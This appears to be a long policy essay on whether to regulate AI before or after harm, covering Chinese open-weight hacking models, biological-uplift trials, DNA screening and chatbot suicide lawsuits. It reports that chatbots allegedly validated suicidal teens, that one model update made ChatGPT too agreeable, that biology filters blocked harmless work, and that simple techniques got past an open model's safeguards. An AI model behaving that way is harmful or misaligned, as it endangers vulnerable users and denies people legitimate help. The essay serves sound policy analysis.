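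The comparison combines two problems. The first is that American companies may come to depend on Chinese models. A company that knows it uses one can replace it, though the chairs estimate that this can take months. The second is that attackers also have the models. No removal programme can reverse that, and stopping Airbnb from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks that use them. The chairs cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

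The chairs also don't oppose publishing weights in general. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) asks whether the United States has enough open models of its own, and the full report's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. That would reduce dependence on China, but the American model could be equally good at hacking, and nobody could recall it either. It might still pass the NTIA's marginal-risk test, because it would appear to add little risk when a similar Chinese model is already public.

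Much of the chairs' concern is about GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. Before publishing the weights, Z.ai announced a two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, during which selected security companies would have access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai loses control of two of its protections, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, when others run the model.

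Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Like Mythos, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but CAISI also called it the most cyber-capable open model so far. A year earlier, no version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated attack without hints.

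### How much warning hosted models give

Monitoring can still help if open models reach dangerous abilities later than hosted ones, because officials can see a danger in a hosted model and prepare before anyone publishes an equivalent. Several organisations have measured this delay by finding the older hosted model that performs most like a new open one.

AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the scores do not show how well the models would do against a protected company. The research group Epoch AI uses indexes that combine many tests, and lists its results in *Open-weight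 models*. Its latest cyber figure, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability | Open models measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Result published October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Released from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
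| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The House chairs write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They rely on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos, published five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Barry's index still shows a lead of at least six months. Both can be right, since an open model may catch up sooner in one skill, such as building attack tools, than it does on average. The figures do not show open models steadily catching up, but the recent ones all leave defenders less than a year.

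Six months is little time for a legislature; the European Union needed eight just to postpone some of its own rules. Software companies may be able to fix their most serious flaws in that time, especially if they can use the hosted model to find them. Protecting against a biological danger would require vaccines, protective equipment or better control over laboratory supplies, which usually take longer.

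An American restriction would also bind only developers within reach of American law, and the most cyber-capable open model, GLM-5.3, is Chinese. A ban on publishing would deprive American users of the benefits of domestic open models, while GLM-5.3 would remain available. Requiring developers to test a model as OpenAI did, by first trying to make it dangerous, would have much smaller drawbacks and could prevent an American company from being the first to publish a model that poses a serious new danger. For dangers that first appear in Chinese open models, the United States would need an agreement with China or defences that are ready in time.

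## Biological weapons and evidence gathered before any attack

The risk of an engineered epidemic is the strongest argument for acting before harm occurs, because an epidemic could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it once it had spread. SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and Amodei's proposal all cover biological weapons.

The danger is also hard to study because, as of December 2026, nobody has publicly linked AI to a mass biological attack. The closest evidence from real use is Anthropic's September 2026 report on five cases in which scientists used its chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported weapons work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked these conversations voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

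Researchers have therefore tried to measure the risk in advance. Most look for uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have.

### Plans on paper

Early studies tested whether AI models helped people write plans for a biological attack. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had one of two AI models, and OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4. Neither found a statistically significant difference, meaning one unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI supplied a version of the model that refused less often. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to help, so RAND could have missed a danger that appears only once someone removes a model's safeguards.

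Anthropic ran its own trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It ran another with trained biologists for its *System Card* (2026) on Mythos Preview. In all four studies, the comparison group could use only the internet.

| Study | Participants | What graders scored | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | Plan for an attack | Slightly worse with one model, slightly better with the other; not significant |
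| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy of a plan to create a threat, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups without weapons expertise | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | About 2.5 times as high |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Detailed virology plan | 64% against 37%; significant, but no plan was fully workable |

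The rows don't form a trend, because the tasks and the participants differ. A ratio also depends on how well people do without AI, and trained biologists do better without it than novices.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 concluded that the company could not rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training meaningful help with biological weapons, though it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters on dangerous biology conversations and better protection of the weights against theft.

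OpenAI acted similarly. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its next models to reach its high-risk class. A month later, OpenAI applied the safeguards for that class to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, and much laboratory work depends on tacit skills that people learn by practising, such as keeping samples free of contamination.

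Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) piloted a test of whether AI improves laboratory skill in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Those with an AI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but with only ten people, the difference could be due to chance.

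*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model the making of a virus. Participants worked only with harmless material.

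Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). So few people succeeded that the result does not establish that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. If just four more people in the AI group had succeeded, their rate would have been 10.4%, more than 50% higher than the other group's.

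Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had.

The other measures tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 69% of participants grew and maintained human cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves less weight. Still, it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely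 for novices using the models of mid-2025.

### Why paper tests and laboratory tests disagree

AI looked far more helpful than this in written and computer-based tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a separate test on computer-based biology tasks, novices who could use AI models for up to 13 hours were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

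Such scores may have misled the people who predicted the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. The virologists expected 40%.

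Tacit skill explains part of the gap. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, and an expert who uses a model can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which a novice often can't do. Participants in both groups of the trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to watch a technique more than read about it.

But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that began with planning at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got the planning step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The other 27 had used plans that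 could not have worked, so their results are weak evidence of their practical skill.

This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct a model's advice much faster than a novice can learn laboratory technique. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The 41% may be too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Only a new trial can show how much the success rate would rise with better advice.

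SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the reanalysis, objects more generally to relying on tacit skill as a barrier to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If so, an average over difficult tasks could hide the danger in an easy one.

The trial's results could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. They also were not trained biologists, whom AI might bring to a dangerous level first. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, by which time developers had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges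 that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect, and recommends a new one every six months.

### What governments and developers found in newer models

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported more worrying results in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

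The first result doesn't contradict the American trial, because writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. The second shows that novices can succeed with AI, but its importance depends on how many of them would have succeeded without it.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that, in the institute's 2026 results, models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. In the same month, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts.

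Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic described the risk from Mythos 5.1, with safeguards, as "low, but still not negligible". Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading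 specialist. The testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which is consistent with the novices' results.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows a similar pattern. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought the work would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, yet graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the second threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. The question is fair, because a company that doesn't choose that score beforehand can find each small increase acceptable, just as each model in a series of open models can look harmless compared with the one before.

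### Who has to prove what

Both sides can cite the novice trial accurately, but each puts the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics can point out that the largest public experiment found no significant help from AI, and that Casado's condition for regulation, that research first establish a marginal risk, is still unmet. Cautious developers can reply that the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase and used models that are now well out of date.

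Sceptics object that "we cannot rule it out" reverses the burden of proof. Nobody can show that a model will never help a terrorist, so this standard could justify restricting any capable model indefinitely, much as the Wingspread form of the precautionary principle would. The objection is strong against a law that bans a release until the developer proves the model is safe, because the developer might never be able to do so, especially if the proof has to come from trials too small to detect a doubling.

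This argument is weaker against Anthropic's 2025 decision to release the model with safeguards it could later relax. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic changed its filters so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had stopped too much harmless work. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. The excess caution hindered biologists, but Anthropic could end most of it with an update.

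A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to publish, and by then millions of people may be using the model. GovAI therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. However, filters don't prevent misuse of a model whose weights are already public.

### How much a small probability matters

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When respondents were asked to suppose that a future trial found AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%.

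If AI raised the yearly probability from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the extra expected loss would be:

(0.007 − 0.003) × $1 trillion = $4 billion a year

A safeguard that removed half of the extra risk would be worth up to $2 billion a year, even though more than 99 years in 100 would have no such outbreak. If the epidemic killed 5 million people, the extra risk would add 20,000 expected deaths a year.

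But the answer depends heavily on the starting guess. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly probability at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The table assumes that AI multiplies each starting probability by seven thirds and that an outbreak does $1 trillion of damage.

| Probability before | Probability after | Extra expected loss per year | Value of removing half |
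|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.012% | $67 million | $33 million |
| 0.3% | 0.7% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | 2.3% | $13 billion | $6.7 billion |

Suppose the safeguard costs developers and their users $500 million a year. That is a bargain on the two higher guesses and a waste of money on the lowest. Even if the outbreak did $10 trillion of damage, the safeguard would be worth only about $330 million on the lowest guess. A very large possible loss therefore does not justify every precaution, and people who agree about how severe an epidemic would be can still reasonably disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

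A few years without such an outbreak would be almost no evidence that the risk is low. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of three years without an outbreak is about 99%. If it is 1.3%, the median forecast assuming half of the novices in a future trial succeed, the chance is still about 96%. Experiments are more useful, because the respondents' estimates moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

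### Screening orders for DNA

Some sceptics of rules on AI models would control materials instead of advice. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. This screening works whether the customer learned from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It also affects fewer people than a filter on biology questions, since most people who ask about viruses never order DNA.

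The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured compulsory screening, calling for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen well. There is no known mass attack with mail-order DNA either, so this rule would also come before the harm it is meant to prevent. People who support compulsory screening but want proof of harm before any rule on AI models therefore can't rely on the burden of proof alone. They need to show that screening works better or costs less than rules on AI models, which may well be true.

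The main weakness of DNA screening is coverage, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. In September 2026, Gounder found gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research. Screening also can't stop someone from misusing dangerous material that a laboratory already holds. AI could weaken screening too, and Anthropic tests whether its models can help a customer evade it.

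ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but governments would mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state with its own weapons programme. The novice trials are therefore most relevant to lone attackers, whom screening is also most likely to stop.

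The value of restricting models depends partly on how well screening works. If screening stopped 80% of attempts and model safeguards independently stopped half, together they would stop 90%. If screening stopped 99%, the same safeguards would raise the total only to 99.5%, and blocking biologists' questions would be much harder to justify. Given the gaps Gounder describes, screening in the United States is not yet that effective.

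## Chatbots and suicide: rules that followed deaths

Most rules on chatbots and suicide came after families had blamed a chatbot for a death, whereas governments that restrict AI because of biological weapons are acting before any known attack. Since 2024, relatives have sued, companies have changed their products and legislators have passed narrow laws, all without a licensing system. These cases are therefore a good test of how well reacting to harm works, although no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

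### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk with invented characters, most of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had first developed the technology. She alleged that the app had misrepresented itself as a real person, drawn her son into an obsessive attachment and caused his death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Google rehired both founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

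The company's main defence was the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courthouse News reports that the company's lawyers cited earlier cases in which families had blamed a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song or on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," they wrote. The comparison is imperfect because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot writes its answers for one person and can respond when that person mentions suicide.

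Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, describes what she decided on the two main legal questions:

- **Speech.** She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the defence could have returned later.
- **Product.** She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks and reporting tools. She did not extend this to the ideas the chatbot expressed.

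The second question matters to people who, like Sacks, would rely on product liability, because strict liability applies to defective products but usually not to services or ideas. The European Union has settled the question for software, but American courts are still deciding it case by case.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the judge was wrong on both points. He thinks words that a model strings together are obviously speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. The free-speech group FIRE also criticised the ruling. Goldman's first point is strong, but the government can regulate some speech, and a missing age check is easier to separate from a chatbot's words than he allows. He also argued that the First Amendment bars governments from requiring age checks online. A month after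 the judge's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornography sites, which weakens that argument.

The judge let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology was built into the app. If that theory succeeded, Goldman warns, any developer that lets other companies build on its model could be strictly liable for those companies' products. Developers might then offer only their own chatbots, which would strengthen the largest companies. Critics of early regulation fear that licensing would have the same result.

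No higher court will rule on these questions in Garcia's case. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and on 15 October Garcia dropped the case permanently. The terms are not in the court record. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, according to the lawsuit described in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. They allege that the company put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, and that the chatbot validated their son's suicidal thoughts. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

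Much of their case concerns what OpenAI could have known at the time. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that flags for self-harm on Raine's account increased tenfold and that ChatGPT still did not disengage. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also says that OpenAI could "identify and stop dangerous conversations" and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

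OpenAI replied in November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still continue a conversation that a counsellor would have handled differently. California law generally requires that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so ChatGPT would not have to be the only cause. OpenAI can use Raine's history to dispute causation, but his parents can also use it to argue that the design was unsafe, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many vulnerable users.

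A newer case may test the point about earlier risk factors. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, sued OpenAI over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The group says he had no history of mental health problems.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the California cases to be handled together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 of them, including Raine's, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and says the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned.

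One decision is unlikely to resolve all the lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge let a murder-suicide case continue separately because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In October 2026 OpenAI was still invoking the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

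By 25 October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

State governments have turned to consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This approach could avoid part of the dispute over causation, because a state may be able to prove that a company misled its customers without proving why a particular person died.

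### How long correction took

Families have also connected chatbots with deaths that preceded Setzer's. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported a man's suicide, which his widow blamed on his conversations with a chatbot in another app, Chai. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who used Character.AI died in November 2023, but her parents did not sue until September 2025.

| Date | Event | Time since Setzer's death | Time since Raine's death |
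|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Belgian newspaper reports a death | 11 months before | |
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies | | |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces new safety measures | 8 months | |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | 13 months | |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | 18 months | 4½ months |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces a 120-day safety plan | 18 months | Just under 5 months |
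| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry | 18½ months | 5 months |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | 19 months | 5½ months |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | 19½ months | 6 months |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | 20 months | 7 months |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chat for under-18s | 21 months | 7½ months |
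| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | 22 months | 8½ months |

The companies responded quickly once they were sued. Character.AI announced its first measures the same day, and OpenAI published its plan a week after the Raines went to court. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations showing acute distress to a more careful model. Most of the delay before these first changes was between a death and the lawsuit that made it public. A duty to report suspected deaths could shorten that delay, but only if the company learns of them, and it often cannot tell why a customer has stopped using its chatbot.

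In the meantime, Character.AI had about 20 million users a month. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million around the time of Raine's death to about 700 million when his parents sued, and passed 800 million by October 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. The inquiry collects information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Garcia testified to a US Senate committee five days after the inquiry opened.

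SB 243, which California state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if someone could reasonably be misled, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law does not require anyone to test or approve a chatbot before release.

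On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. He worried that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

### What OpenAI's estimate can and cannot show

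OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If the share was the same when Raine died, about 750,000 people had such conversations each week.

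The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people at risk. Because few users are at risk, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate substantially. If the true share were 0.1%, and the detector found four fifths of those people but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, OpenAI would measure 0.15%, and almost half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

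Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People already in distress may go to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at night. People in distress also call crisis lines, and the number of calls is not evidence that crisis lines cause suicide. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

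The number of suicides among ChatGPT users does not show whether ChatGPT caused them. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, a change that would be hard to see in national statistics. Lawsuits can't show whether it causes more deaths than it prevents, because a family may sue over a death but nobody reports a death that a chatbot prevented.

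The 1.2 million figure is better evidence of how much depends on the quality of the answers. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, compared with the version of GPT-5 released in August. On a test of deliberately difficult conversations, its automatic grader rated 91% of the new version's answers as satisfactory, up from 77%. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o, the older model at issue in the Raine case. But OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the test cases, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The results also don't show whether better answers prevented any deaths.

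### What studies have found about effects

No published trial has measured whether general-purpose chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Such a trial would need an enormous number of participants, and researchers could not ethically give at-risk people a chatbot they expected to be harmful. Existing studies measure milder outcomes or evaluate the chatbots' answers.

In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is worse than having none.

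Roy Perlis and colleagues found a similar association in a survey of almost 21,000 American adults, published in 2026. People who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, has produced better results. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested it in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average over four weeks, more than in a group still waiting for access. The researchers had trained Therabot for this purpose and monitored its conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about companion chatbots designed for entertainment.

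In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the responses with clinicians' ratings of how dangerous a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude did not directly answer the questions rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions rated moderately dangerous. The study used single questions, which are easier for chatbots to handle than the months-long conversations in the lawsuits.

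Together these studies make it plausible that a chatbot's design can help or harm vulnerable people. They do not show how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented.

### The case that reacting worked

Supporters of Sacks's approach can point out that publicity and the threat of damages were enough to bring about two large changes, parental controls at OpenAI and the end of open-ended chat for minors at Character.AI, without a licence, a verdict or a federal law. OpenAI had responded quickly to complaints even before the lawsuit. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) notes that in April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable and withdrew it about a week later.

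People's use of ChatGPT also revealed a problem that testing had missed or underrated. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it later built tests for such conversations. This fits Gans's argument that people discover some harms only through use. A legislature writing rules in 2022 might have required a crisis message after every mention of suicide. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already directed Raine to help more than 100 times, so that rule alone would probably have changed little.

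The later laws were narrow because legislators knew which products and users to cover. Unlike the companies' own promises, SB 243 also binds competitors that nobody has sued and prevents a company from dropping its crisis procedure once public attention fades.

It's harder to tell how much safer the products became. Kentucky's attorney general cites Character.AI conversations from 2025, after the company had announced its first measures, in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. But Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). If Kentucky is right, the first changes were inadequate and the later ones did more.

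### The case that correction came too late

People who want earlier rules can reply that someone foresaw the danger. According to Garcia's complaint, Google decided in 2021 not to launch the chatbot technology behind Character.AI after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. Goldman cautions that the judge had to take this allegation as true and could not consider how either company had since responded to the warning. But the Belgian case was public 19 months before Character.AI announced its measures in October 2024.

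Some of the remedies also required no new knowledge. Crisis referrals, parental controls and age limits were already common on social media. Waiting to learn more therefore had little value, because no death was needed to show that a companion chatbot for teenagers should have a procedure for suicidal users. A legislature could have required one in 2023 at little cost, without creating an approval regime. This argument is weaker for long conversations, where the right safeguard was less obvious.

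The laws on catastrophic risk would not have covered these deaths. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides would not meet SB 53's threshold, which applies to a single incident. A developer can therefore follow a strict safety framework for weapons and cyberattacks and still sell an unsafe companion chatbot to children.

Liability also worked unevenly when judged by Shavell's conditions. The families could sue because they had records of the conversations and knew which company had made the chatbot. A person whose depression worsens slightly may never suspect the chatbot, and someone who dies without close relatives may have no one to check their conversations.

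Ability to pay has also become a problem. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that Disney will buy some of its assets for less than 2% of that valuation. The families who settled secured the last court approvals a day before the filing, but later claimants may have to compete with other creditors for what is left.

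The deaths were irreversible for the victims and their families, but companies, courts and legislatures could still correct the products. Fixing problems after the fact would fail against a harm that spreads faster than people can correct it. SB 243 took effect 22 months after Setzer died, whereas Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months of the first reports.

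## Models that find software flaws, and the withdrawal of June 2026

Chatbot makers learned about some of their products' dangers from lawsuits, but a developer can discover through testing that its model finds software flaws, because the software's maker can check whether each flaw is real. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, and withheld it from the public. Two months later an order from the Trump administration, which opposes licences for AI models, led the company to withdraw that model's two successors.

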